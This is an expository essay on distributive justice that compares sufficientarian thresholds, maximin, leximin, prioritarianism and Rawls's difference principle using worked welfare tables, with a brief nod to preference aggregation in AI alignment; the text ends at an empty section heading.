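# Sufficiency Thresholds, Maximin and Leximin as Protections for the Worst Off

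## Five rules for protecting the worst off, compared on one example

Sufficiency thresholds, maximin and leximin are rules for judging choices that affect many people. Philosophers and economists developed them as alternatives to utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, regardless of how it is distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a computer-science paper that itself uses total welfare as its objective, notes that by this standard, a world where half the population has welfare 1 and the other half 0 is exactly as good as one where everyone has 0.5. The option with the largest total may therefore leave someone very badly off if others gain enough.

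Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and the other suffering from a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit represented the outcomes as 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the disabled child in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30. Nagel nonetheless thought it more urgent to help the child who is worse off, though he allowed that other considerations could outweigh this urgency. The rules below differ in how much weight they give it.

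Designers of AI systems face the same problem when one system serves many people. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers two types of user with completely different preferences, one making up 99% of the population and the other 1%. Maximising total welfare aligns the algorithm fully with the majority and hurts the minority. Developers cannot avoid this problem by training on human ratings. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting one score to raters who really disagree already aggregates their preferences.

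### Welfare levels and how to rank them

Every rule here starts from a list of welfare levels, with one number per person for how well that person's life goes. The numbers follow Parfit's usage, in which a rise from 99 to 100 is roughly as large a benefit as a rise from 9 to 10, whoever receives it. Money is different, because the same amount usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Parfit added that such numbers look more precise than any real comparison between two lives could be.

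Some economists go further and reject comparisons of welfare between people. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng defends these comparisons and notes that questions about distribution depend on them. He seems clearly right about this dependence, because without some comparison nobody can say who is worst off. But maximin and leximin require only a ranking of people from worst off to best off, while adding up welfare also requires the sizes of gains and losses.

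A social welfare ordering is a rule that ranks every possible list of welfare levels from better to worse, with ties allowed. *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy* (Nakada and Sakamoto, 2024) sets out the requirements that economists usually test such orderings against. Under the strong Pareto principle, an outcome is better if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Continuity requires that very small changes in welfare never reverse a ranking abruptly.

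Under the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off person is an improvement if the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses and does not end up better off than the giver, and nobody else's level changes. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, calls such transfers non-leaky and non-rank-switching. Ranking outcomes by total welfare violates the principle because such a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

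There are two ways to build in more concern for the badly off. Lexical priority puts one aim before another, so that no amount of the second can outweigh any amount of the first. Prioritarianism, which Parfit called the Priority View, instead gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, so enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a benefit to the worse off.

### Three people and a threshold of 10

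Suppose that a choice among five options affects three people, and that a person needs a welfare level of at least 10 to have enough. The people appear in the same order for every option, and the first is never better off than either of the others.

| Option | Welfare levels | Total | People with enough | Total shortfall from 10 | Lowest level | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 9, 40 | 51 | 1 | 9 | 2 | Largest sum |
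| H | 3, 10, 11 | 24 | 2 | 7 | 3 | Headcount rule |
| S | 5, 9, 12 | 26 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Shortfall rule |
| M | 6, 6, 13 | 25 | 1 | 8 | 6 | Maximin (tied with L) |
| L | 6, 7, 7 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Maximin (tied with M), leximin |

Maximising the sum selects U, almost entirely because one person there has 40. The headcount rule, which many writers trace to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, maximises the number of people who have enough. It selects H, the only option in which two people reach 10. The shortfall rule minimises the total amount by which people fall below 10, so it selects S, where the gaps are 5 and 1. Maximin selects the option whose lowest level is highest. John Rawls's difference principle applies the same concern to the worst-off group in a society. M and L tie under maximin because both have a lowest level of 6. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second lowest levels, and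 it selects L because L has 7 and M has 6.

H is the oddest winner in the table. Moving one unit from the second person in H, who has 10, to the first, who has 3, gives (4, 9, 11), which the Pigou-Dalton principle counts as an improvement. Giving the first and third persons one more unit each, without taking any from the second, then produces S. Any ordering that satisfies both Pigou-Dalton and strong Pareto must therefore rank S above H. The headcount rule ranks H above S because the second person drops from 10 to 9 and falls below the threshold. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, list the conflict with each principle among the basic shortcomings of Frankfurt's version. The only argument for H over S seems to be that crossing the threshold matters enormously in itself.

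The shortfall rule does better here, but in its plain form it has two defects. If the third person in S rose from 12 to 40, or dropped to 10, the total shortfall would still be 6, which violates strong Pareto. Transferring one unit from the second person to the first, giving (6, 8, 12), also leaves the shortfall at 6, so the rule gives no extra weight to the person furthest below the line. More elaborate threshold views fix the first defect by using welfare above the line to break ties, and the second by giving larger gaps more than proportional weight.

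Maximin is insensitive in another way, since one person's level determines the whole score. As *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* notes, one person at 0 makes the score 0 whatever everyone else has. Leximin compares the other ranks, but only to break ties, and this ordering causes sudden reversals. If the first person in L falls from 6 to 5.99, M has the higher lowest level and so ranks above L. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) gives a two-person example in which leximin ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), but lowering the 1 in (1, 3) by any amount reverses the order. The headcount rule violates continuity too. If the second person in H falls from 10 to 9.99, the count drops from two to one and H loses its lead.

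### Prioritarianism as a rival view

Prioritarianism aims to show concern for the worse off without such jumps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out the standard form, which applies a function g to each welfare level w and ranks outcomes by the sum g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ). The function always rises, so every benefit counts for something, but it rises more slowly at higher levels, so the same benefit counts for less there.

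How much less depends on the choice of g. A well-known family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, uses g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where a larger γ means stronger priority for the worse off, and the natural logarithm takes over when γ = 1. Applied to the five options, the formula gives a different winner as γ rises:

| γ | Option with the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1 | U |
| 2 and 3 | S |
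| 4 and 5 | M |
| 6 and above | L |

H never comes first, because every prioritarian ordering satisfies both Pigou-Dalton and strong Pareto. Prioritarianism gives the same result as the sum when the priority is mild and the same result as leximin when it is extreme.

Parfit argued for prioritarianism using an analogy with altitude. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, he argued, a benefit to someone at a low level of well-being matters more because of that level, not because other people are at a higher one. Prioritarians therefore see nothing good in the better off losing their advantages when nobody gains. Those who think inequality is bad in itself have to say that such a loss would be in one way an improvement, and this implication is the basis of what Parfit called the Levelling Down Objection.

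A formal argument also supports prioritarianism over leximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ordering must be prioritarian if it depends only on people's welfare, treats everyone alike, and satisfies strong Pareto, Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity. Separability requires that people whose welfare is the same in two outcomes make no difference to how those outcomes compare. Leximin meets all of these conditions except continuity, so its defenders have to explain why continuity should be rejected. Because few people have firm intuitions about such a technical requirement taken alone, the argument has to be about the consequences of giving it up.

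Prioritarianism also has problems. Parfit conceded that it does not fix how much priority the worse off should get, and that people must use their judgment. In the Atkinson table, four of the five options can win, depending on how much priority is chosen. The formula also does not work for lives so bad that their welfare is negative. Nebel rejects the Atkinson family for that reason, though other choices of g remain open.

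A deeper worry is that prioritarianism will accept a large loss to someone badly off if enough better-off people each gain a little. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, credit this worry to the philosopher Roger Crisp. For example, a policy might take one person from 5 down to 2. With γ = 2, no gain to a single person already at 12 could justify this, however large, but 47 people each rising from 12 to 13 would. With the line at 10, a view that gives lexical priority to people below it would refuse the exchange however many people rose from 12 to 13.

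### Where the rules part

That refusal is only as justified as the choice of threshold. The example stipulated a threshold of 10. With a threshold of 7, the shortfall rule selects L, and with a threshold of 20 it selects U, the option that a threshold was supposed to guard against. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, find the literature on sufficiency remarkably elusive about how to identify the threshold. Adler and colleagues treat it as a kind of poverty line, fixed independently of how welfare is distributed. Maximin and leximin do not need a threshold.

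They can, however, impose large losses on everyone else. Moving from U to L raises the first person by 4, while the second loses 2 and the third loses 33. Leximin would still recommend the move if the third person lost 33,000. The shortfall rule recommends moving from U to S, where the first person gains 3 and the third loses 28. The most contested issue between the rules is probably whether such exchanges are acceptable, and whether it matters that the losers still have enough.

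The rules also disagree about risk, which the table left out by treating welfare levels as certain. Suppose a policy gives a person a 99% chance of 20 and a 1% chance of 2, and the alternative is a sure 10. Judged ex ante, by expected welfare, the gamble is worth 19.82, far above the line. Judged ex post, by the levels people may end up with, it has an expected shortfall of 0.08, while the sure 10 has none, so the shortfall rule rejects the gamble. Maximin also rejects it if applied to the worst possible result. A prioritarian with γ = 2 accepts it. Adler and colleagues regard this as a fundamental difference, because a threshold view that judges ex post treats even a very small probability of severe insufficiency as critically important, and prioritarianism does not.

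## The case for a sufficiency threshold

The modern debate about thresholds goes back to Harry Frankfurt's article *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Frankfurt argued that economic equality has no moral importance in itself and that what matters is whether each person has enough money. If everyone did, it would be of "no moral consequence" that some people had more than others. In his later book *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote more cautiously that such differences would be of "no special or deliberate concern". Philosophers call the family of views that grew out of this idea sufficientarianism. Its defenders agree that benefits to people below some threshold take priority over benefits to people above it, but disagree about how strong the priority is and what matters above the threshold.

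Frankfurt set the standard well above survival. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) quotes his definition, on which a person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, to have no more than he has. Such a person may still be unhappy, but Frankfurt explained that he cannot reasonably blame this on having too little money (quoted in Shields 2012, *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*). The threshold can therefore fall at different incomes for different people, depending on their aims and circumstances, as *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) notes. Many later writers apply the idea to welfare instead of money, so that one level can serve for everyone.

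Frankfurt was less definite about what to do when some people must go without enough. Benbaji (2005), in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, considers it uncharitable to read the headcount rule into Frankfurt's doctrine. Under that rule, if two people will stay below the threshold whatever anyone does, the difference between a painful death at ten and a quick, painless one at twenty doesn't matter. Benbaji instead treats the threshold as a "priority line", below which people have a special claim to help, whether or not the help would carry them over it.

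### Crisp's argument from compassion

Roger Crisp bases an argument for a threshold on the worry, discussed earlier, that prioritarianism lets small gains to many well-off people outweigh large gains to a few badly off people. In his main example, ten people are at a welfare level of 1 and 15,000 people are at 98. One option relieves the ten of their pain and raises each to 51. The other gives each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which raises them to 99. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, gives a moral weight of 100 to a rise from 1 to 2, a weight of 99 to a rise from 2 to 3, and so on down to 1 for a rise from 100 to 101. The pain relief is then worth 3,775 per person, or 37,750 in all. The chocolates are worth 3 each, or 45,000 in all, so a prioritarian with these weights must choose the chocolates. Different weights would change the number of chocolates needed,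 but enough of them would still outweigh the pain relief.

Maximin avoids this result, but Crisp finds its own implications almost as absurd as levelling down. If one person in serious pain is at 8.9 and 1,000 people in nearly as much pain are at 9.1, maximin favours giving the one person a chocolate over relieving the pain of the thousand. Crisp also considers a compromise that gives less weight to the number of beneficiaries the better off they are. This can favour relieving the thousand's pain, but he thinks it gives the wrong answer when everyone is doing well. He imagines ten Beverly Hills residents who are rich in welfare, at 80, and 10,000 who are super-rich, at 90. Fine wine can go to only one group, and would raise each member by 2. If numbers count for little enough at these levels, the ten should get the wine, which seems absurd to him. Even if the groups were the same size, he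 sees no reason to favour the one at 80. He concludes that priority for the worse off disappears entirely once people are well enough off.

Crisp therefore proposes the compassion principle, which gives non-trivial benefits to people below the threshold absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Among people below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipients are, the more of them there are and the larger it is. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests that maximising total welfare is a plausible rule there. The threshold lies where an impartial spectator, who imagines herself in everyone's position, would stop feeling compassion. She might still want to give a very well-off person a painkiller for a headache, but Crisp classes this as ordinary benevolence.

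But Crisp's two main examples support different conclusions. The wine case suggests that priority runs out at some high level, though it could do so gradually. Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, calls this gradual version weak sufficientarianism. It fits Crisp's judgment about the wine, but it still lets enough chocolates outweigh the pain relief. To avoid that result, Crisp needs priority to end abruptly, so that people just below the line have absolute priority over people just above it. Benbaji points out that the wine case supports a higher line and the chocolate case a lower one, because a line high enough to explain the indifference about wine would give absolute priority to people who are already doing very well.

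Benbaji also suggests that the chocolates seem wrong because the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who receive it. Each of the ten would gain 50, and each of the 15,000 would gain 1. He supports this explanation with a choice between curing one young person of a deadly disease and giving one very pleasant day to all 100,000 people who are dying of it. He would choose the cure, even though he stipulates that the pleasant days add up to more welfare. The threshold cannot explain this judgment, because everyone in the case is below any plausible threshold.

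Crisp discusses a similar choice between releasing one person from torture and curing the migraines of several thousand people just below the threshold. He replies that his principle allows the size of a benefit to be given enough weight to favour the torture victim. This seems right, but a prioritarian could say the same about the chocolates. The example is better evidence against simply adding up small benefits than for a threshold.

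The wine case is more direct evidence, though it is not conclusive either. Benbaji uses a version with Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, and asks whether one being worse off than the other is any reason to benefit him first. Prioritarians can answer that it is, but that the reason is too slight to notice. Benbaji thinks such comparisons are irrelevant between people that well off, though he concedes that people's reactions will depend on which theory they already accept. It is hard to see how anyone could distinguish a weight of zero from a very small one by intuition alone.

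### Several thresholds

A single line can also be too crude. Benbaji considers a single-level doctrine that gives no extra concern to the worst off among those below the line. Under this doctrine, a one-unit benefit would matter equally whether it went to someone with a violent cancer or to someone just below the line with a chronic skin disease. Crisp avoids this by giving priority to the worse off at every level below the line. Benbaji instead proposes a multi-level doctrine with several priority lines. A benefit matters more if its recipient is below more of these lines, if more people receive it and if it is larger. Size counts for more than the number of recipients, and no line has absolute priority.

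Benbaji proposes at least three thresholds. The lowest is the threshold of personhood, below which someone has lost the mental capacities that make a human being a person. Suppose this threshold lies at −30, and someone just above it will drop to −31 without help. The same resources could instead raise another person from −25 to −20. Benbaji expects most people to help the first, although the second would gain more. He thinks the first person's claim would lose this special urgency if their personhood were secure, even if the gap between the two people stayed the same.

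The pain threshold separates suffering from its absence at a given moment. If a pill could either raise one person from −1 to 0 by preventing pain or raise another from 0 to 10 by giving pleasure, Benbaji would give it to the person facing pain. For people above the luxury threshold, a small further benefit is something like another holiday or an even better wine. This threshold also applies to how people are doing at a particular time. Benbaji needs it to do so for cases in which two people who have had long and happy lives both need the same life-saving drug, because their past good fortune does not stop them from being badly off now.

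Benbaji gives no weight to differences in welfare between two neighbouring lines. He illustrates this with two patients in severe pain, Alice with five years to live and Bob with three, whose lives are still worth living. A scarce medicine could give either of them one pain-free year. Bob is worse off overall, but Benbaji sees no reason to prefer him. He admits that others will disagree. A drawback of his view is that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is never an improvement if both stay between the same two lines. Within each band, as under the plain shortfall rule, it makes no difference who is worst off. Robert Huseby, whom Timmer lists with Benbaji as a defender of several thresholds on one scale, distinguishes a minimal from a maximal level of sufficiency.

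### What a threshold view has to claim

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal identified two theses that versions of the sufficiency doctrine have in common. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to have enough to escape deprivation. The negative thesis denies that certain further distributive requirements, such as equality or priority for the worse off, apply once people have enough. Someone can accept the positive thesis and reject the negative one, for example by holding that everyone must have enough and that inequality above that level is still unfair.

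The negative thesis is also ambiguous. It may mean that welfare above the threshold does not count at all, or only that nobody above the threshold has priority over anyone else there. Crisp suggests that total welfare should decide above the threshold, which fits the second reading. On this view, further benefits to well-off people are still good, and larger ones are better. The two readings lead to different formal rules.

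Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with a weaker one, the shift thesis. In *Reply to Critics* (2017), he states the positive thesis as the claim that there are weighty reasons, not merely instrumental ones, to secure enough for people. The shift thesis adds that once people have enough, there is "a discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight" of the reasons to benefit them further. The marginal weight is how much one more unit of benefit matters.

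One way a shift can arise, Shields says, is from two competing reasons. Suppose that one reason to benefit a person gives the next unit a weight of 15 − w, where w is the person's welfare level, and that another always gives it a weight of 5. If only the weightier reason counts, the weight of a further unit falls steadily until the person reaches 10 and stays at 5 after that. The weight never jumps, but its rate of change goes abruptly from −1 to 0. Under the Atkinson formulas, by contrast, the weight keeps falling smoothly however well off the person becomes.

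A shift can also come from what Shields calls a satiable reason, which stops applying once someone has satisfied it. His example is the reason to secure the social conditions in which people can hold their beliefs freely. Once those conditions are in place, that reason no longer applies, although other reasons for helping the same person may remain. On this account, the negative thesis describes one particular shift, from some distributive reasons to none. Shields thinks threshold views are more promising without this thesis, and he leaves open which principle should apply above the threshold.

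Timmer argues that the theses usually used to define sufficientarianism obscure what threshold views share with their rivals. He instead defines it by three claims. The continuum claim is that at least two of the ranges that matter for justice lie on a single scale, such as welfare. The priority claim is that there are non-instrumental reasons to put benefits in certain ranges before benefits in others. The deficiency claim is that lower ranges have more priority.

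Prioritarians can accept the continuum claim, but they have no basic reason to divide the scale into ranges. Rawls ranks basic liberties above equal opportunity, and equal opportunity above the distribution of resources. On Timmer's account, he therefore accepts the priority claim, but he rejects the continuum claim because these are different goods on different scales. The comparison supports Timmer's defence of thresholds against the charge of arbitrariness, because sufficientarians are not alone in giving some benefits categorical priority.

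Timmer also points out that "priority below the threshold" has two meanings. It can mean giving priority to any benefit for someone below the line, or only to benefits that lift someone over it. He thinks sufficientarians should accept both and say which comes first when they conflict. The shortfall rule uses only the first meaning, and the headcount rule uses only the second.

### Axioms for the headcount rule

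In *Sufficientarianism*, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022) define the headcount rule for welfare levels between 0 and 1. Under this rule, outcome a is at least as good as outcome b exactly when at least as many people are at or above the threshold in a as in b. They prove that an ordering has this form if and only if it meets four conditions. Two of these are familiar, namely separability and the mild requirement that raising people's welfare never makes an outcome worse.

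The other two are more distinctive. The prioritarian threshold condition requires that there be some level, strictly between 0 and 1, such that everyone having exactly that level is better than one person falling below it while all the others share some common level, however high. Absolute individual improvement says that if outcome a is better than b, and one person's level in a is raised to the maximum of 1, then a must remain at least as good as b, however that same person's level changes in b. Alcantud and colleagues connect this with Frankfurt's conviction that what matters is whether each individual has a good life, since a person at the maximum surely has one.

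Together these conditions imply the negative thesis in its strict form. Suppose there are two people and the threshold is 0.5. The prioritarian threshold condition implies that (0.5, 0.5) is better than (1, 0.4). If we raise the second person's welfare to 1 in both outcomes, absolute individual improvement implies that (0.5, 1) is at least as good as (1, 1). But raising someone's welfare never makes things worse, so (1, 1) is also at least as good as (0.5, 1). These two outcomes are therefore equally good, although the first person has twice as much welfare in (1, 1). A similar argument covers every case in which everyone has enough.

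The case depends heavily on absolute individual improvement, an axiom that is hard to accept without already favouring the rule. With a threshold of 0.6, the outcome (0.8, 0.2) is better than (0.3, 0.5) because only the first outcome gives anyone enough. Suppose the first person's level rises to 1 in the first outcome and 0.9 in the second. The axiom requires (1, 0.2) to be at least as good as (0.9, 0.5), so a gain of 0.1 for someone near the top makes up for a loss of 0.3 to someone near the bottom.

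Alcantud and colleagues do not present their axioms as compelling, and they say that anyone who finds one of them unacceptable should reject the headcount rule. They also show that a principle of non-interference can replace both absolute individual improvement and the condition about raising welfare. This principle says that if only one person's welfare changes, and it moves in the same direction in both outcomes, society must not reverse its strict preference against that person. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which gives the headcount rule a liberal basis that its defenders have seldom claimed.

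The prioritarian threshold condition still assumes that a suitable level exists. Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, avoid that assumption. They rank allocations of consumption goods, such as food and clean water, without starting from a measure of welfare. Their main axiom, sufficientarian judgment, applies when everyone has the same bundle of goods. If a change in Alice's bundle makes society worse, then no change in Bob's bundle, or in any other single person's, may improve on the new situation. For example, if (0, 5) is worse than (5, 5), where Alice's amount is listed first, then (0, 7) cannot be better than (0, 5).

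Combined with separability, equal treatment of all individuals and a complete, consistent ranking, this axiom yields a set of sufficient bundles. By separability, society can grade bundles by which is better for a person to have, whatever others have. The main step is to show that there are at most two grades. Suppose there were three, high, middle and low, and everyone began with a middle bundle. If Alice drops to a low one, society is worse off, so by sufficientarian judgment raising Bob from middle to high brings no improvement. But by separability it must bring one, because high is better than middle for Bob whatever Alice has, so there cannot be three grades. The upper grade is the sufficient set, and society ranks allocations by how many people have a bundle in it.

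The proof shows that a sharp division between enough and not enough can follow from axioms that don't include one, but it doesn't show where the division lies. If society is indifferent between all allocations, the set of sufficient bundles may be empty or contain every bundle. Sufficientarian judgment is also very demanding, as Chambers and Ye acknowledge, because it gives no weight to Bob's gains while Alice has fallen behind. A weaker version allows his gains some weight, but never enough to make up fully for her loss. For two people, this version leads to a form of leximin.

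### Shortfalls and absolute priority

Bossert and colleagues follow Crisp more closely. The simplest version of their rule adds up g(u) − g(θ) for everyone below the threshold θ, where u is a person's welfare level and g is a function that rises with welfare. Each term is negative, and the outcome with the higher sum is better. The rule compares the corresponding sums for people at or above the threshold only when the sums for those below it are equal. A gain above the threshold therefore makes an outcome better when nothing changes below it, as strong Pareto requires.

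The function g must be strictly concave below the threshold, so each further unit of welfare adds less than the one before. This gives extra weight to people far below the threshold. One way to do this is to raise each person's shortfall from the threshold to a power greater than 1 before adding the shortfalls together. The totals below use the five options from the earlier example and a threshold of 10, and the option with the lowest total ranks first.

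| Option | Gaps below 10 | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Sum of cubed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 8, 1 | 9 | 65 | 513 |
| H | 7 | 7 | 49 | 343 |
| S | 5, 1 | 6 | 26 | 126 |
| M | 4, 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| L | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 34 | 118 |

S wins with plain or squared gaps, while L comes last with plain gaps, third with squared gaps and first with cubed gaps. Squaring also makes the rule sensitive to transfers below the line, which don't change the plain total. Moving one unit from the second person in S to the first reduces the squared total from 26 to 20. A defender of this rule therefore has to choose how much priority to give the worse off below the line, just as a prioritarian has to choose γ.

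Absolute priority is the axiom that makes the rule sufficientarian. It divides the people in each outcome into a lower group, below the threshold, and an upper group, at or above it. If one outcome's lower group is better, taken alone, than the other's, then that whole outcome is better, however much people above the threshold would gain from the alternative. If the lower groups are equally good, the outcome with the better upper group is better. The axiom does not settle how to compare the lower groups, so shortfall rules and the headcount rule can still disagree about that.

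Bossert and colleagues describe a wider class that connects these rules by allowing a fixed penalty for each person below the line, on top of that person's gap. With squared gaps and a penalty of c, S totals 26 + 2c and H totals 49 + c, because two people fall short in S and one in H. If c is greater than 23, H ranks above S, as it did under the headcount rule. If the penalty is large enough, the number of people below the line almost always determines the ranking. Bossert and colleagues exclude the headcount rule even as a limiting case by adding a transfer principle that also applies across the threshold.

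Another version compares only shortfalls and ignores everything above the line. Many poverty measures work this way and, like the plain shortfall rule, they conflict with strong Pareto. Bossert and colleagues consider them unsuitable for judging whole distributions of welfare. This version captures the strict reading of the negative thesis, but Crisp's arguments do not require that reading. The wine case is meant to show that well-off people have no claim to priority over one another, and someone can accept this and still think more wine is better than less.

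### Priority that other benefits can outweigh

A threshold view can give welfare below the line extra weight instead of lexical priority. A simple version counts each unit below the line k times as much as a unit above it. If welfare is measured from a threshold of 10, option S scores 2 − 6k and option U scores 30 − 9k, so S wins only if k exceeds about 9.3. If the third person in U had 400 instead of 40, k would have to exceed about 129 for S to win, whereas under lexical priority S wins in either case. Timmer also mentions weighted views on which the priority can give way for other reasons, such as when people lack enough through their own fault or choice.

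This version satisfies continuity, because a small change in anyone's welfare changes the score only slightly. It is also close to prioritarianism, because the score is still a sum over everyone and the weight falls as people become better off, though only in one step at the threshold. It loses much of what made the threshold distinctive, and the philosopher Lasse Nielsen objects to weighted views on these grounds. He thinks letting other reasons outweigh sufficiency betrays the conviction that securing enough for everyone is paramount. Shields replies that he does not believe there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose relief matters more than every other possible benefit.

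## The case for Rawls's difference principle

Sufficientarians give lexical priority to people below a threshold. John Rawls instead gave it to basic liberties and fair opportunities, and he set no threshold in the distribution of income and wealth. His difference principle governs economic inequality within justice as fairness, the theory he first set out at book length in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Many readers took the principle to rest on extreme caution, so Rawls rebuilt the case for it in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) around reciprocity between people who cooperate.

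### Two principles and their order

The principle of equal liberty gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties. These include freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties such as the right to vote, freedom of association, the integrity of the person and the protections of the rule of law. A second principle, which governs social and economic inequalities, has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The difference principle requires the remaining inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society.

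These requirements have lexical priority in the order given here, so a government could not take the vote from a group on the ground that its members would block policies needed for economic growth, even if that growth would help the poorest. Rawls applied the difference principle only where institutions meet the prior requirements, and left open how far it holds elsewhere.

Rawls also allowed, in a footnote, that a requirement to meet basic needs might come before everything else, at least where people could not understand or use their liberties without it. This amounts to a low sufficiency threshold, though he justified it by what citizens need to be free. He counted a social minimum for basic needs among the constitutional essentials but left the difference principle to ordinary legislation, partly because people can reasonably disagree about whether an economy satisfies it.

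### What the difference principle governs

The difference principle applies to what Rawls called the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, social and economic institutions taken as one system. He distinguished regulating these institutions from dividing a given stock of goods among people who did nothing to produce it. Citizens produce what they share, and Rawls denied that anyone can judge their shares apart from the rules under which they earned them. He compared such rules to the draft in professional basketball, where the champions choose last among the new players. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched from year to year without adjusting the score of any game. Taxes and inheritance laws can similarly keep an economy fair over time without correcting individual transactions. The earlier choice among five lists of welfare levels is a problem of dividing a given stock,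 so it tests maximin but not the difference principle as Rawls understood it.

Rawls also measured people's positions differently. He compared their shares of primary goods, which are the things that free and equal citizens need whatever their particular aims. There are five kinds:

- basic rights and liberties
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation
- the powers of offices and positions of responsibility
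- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, such as public recognition that everyone has equal rights

People with different religions and philosophies will not agree on what makes a life go well, but Rawls hoped they could agree on this list. Its items are also publicly observable, unlike happiness. However, the least advantaged in Rawls's sense may not be the people with the lowest welfare. Nagel's disabled child could grow up to have an average income and a great deal of pain, and an index of income would not put that person in the bottom group. Rawls assumed that everyone has the abilities needed to cooperate fully in society, and he discussed health care separately.

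Where liberties and opportunities are secure, the least advantaged are the income class with the lowest expectations over a complete life. A single very unlucky person therefore can't determine how a society ranks, as they could if maximin applied to individuals. The least advantaged can also be different people under different schemes. Derek Parfit and John Broome imagined three constitutions for India in 1800. The first gives Indians and British 100 each, the second gives Indians 120 and British 110, and the third gives Indians 115 and British 140. The difference principle selects the third because its worst-off group has 115, the highest minimum of the three. Yet the Indians, who are worst off under the third, would have had 120 under the second. Rawls replied that "the least advantaged" refers to whoever occupies the lowest position under each scheme, so the Indians have no special claim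 as Indians.

The principle also doesn't require a society to keep growing richer forever to benefit its poorest members. Rawls wanted to leave room for John Stuart Mill's idea of a just society that has stopped accumulating capital. The principle requires that, whatever the society's level of wealth, lowering the expectations of the better off would also lower those of the worse off.

### The original position

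To decide between principles, Rawls imagined an agreement among representatives, each acting as trustee for one citizen, in what he called the original position. The representatives know the general facts of psychology and politics, but a "veil of ignorance" hides the class, talents, religion and values of the citizens they represent, so none of them can tailor the principles to favor their own citizen. They must agree unanimously on principles from a list drawn mostly from the history of political philosophy. Anyone can carry out this thought experiment at any time by reasoning under the same restrictions.

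The representatives' agreement also differs from a bet because it commits people to principles for life, whereas a gambler who loses can try to recover the loss. The representatives must be confident that those people could honour the principles even from the worst position in society. Rawls called the burden of doing so the strains of commitment.

As a rule for choice under uncertainty, maximin selects the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls did not recommend this rule for ordinary decisions. He argued that it is reasonable under three conditions, which he thought the original position meets to a sufficient degree:

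- The chooser has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares little for gains above what the rule secures.
- The other options have possible outcomes that one could hardly accept.

Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, examines these conditions using a payoff table from *A Theory of Justice*. The payoffs are amounts of primary goods, and the chooser does not know which circumstance will occur.

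| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects d3 from the table. Maximizing the average payoff also selects d3 if all three circumstances are equally likely, but it selects a different option if circumstance 1 is improbable enough. If the other two circumstances are equally likely, d2 has a higher average than d3 once the probability of circumstance 1 falls below about 21%.

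The condition about gains changes this calculation. Hubin supposes that payoffs above 5 add very little value, so the payoffs, measured by what the chooser cares about, become −8, 5.2 and 5.9 for d2 and 5, 5.1 and 5.3 for d3. Now d2 has the higher average only if the probability of circumstance 1 is below about 2.6%. By choosing d3, the chooser gives up almost nothing and may avoid a disaster. As Hubin points out, this reasoning still assumes that the disaster is more than negligibly likely. A chooser who knew nothing about the probabilities would have no basis for that assumption.

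Rawls's best application of the rule concerns liberty. He compared his two principles together with the principle of maximising average utility. In some societies, average utility might be highest if a small religious minority had less freedom than everyone else. A representative does not know whether the client belongs to such a minority. Rawls thought that a representative who gambled on this would fail to understand what religious convictions mean to those who hold them. His two principles rule out that outcome, and he argued that under them the least advantaged would still have secure liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate income. It seems reasonable to refuse the gamble even without precise probabilities.

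But this comparison tests the principles together, and Rawls conceded that it gives little support to the difference principle in particular. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he wrote that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for the liberties and is unlikely ever to be as strong.

### Why maximise a satisfactory minimum?

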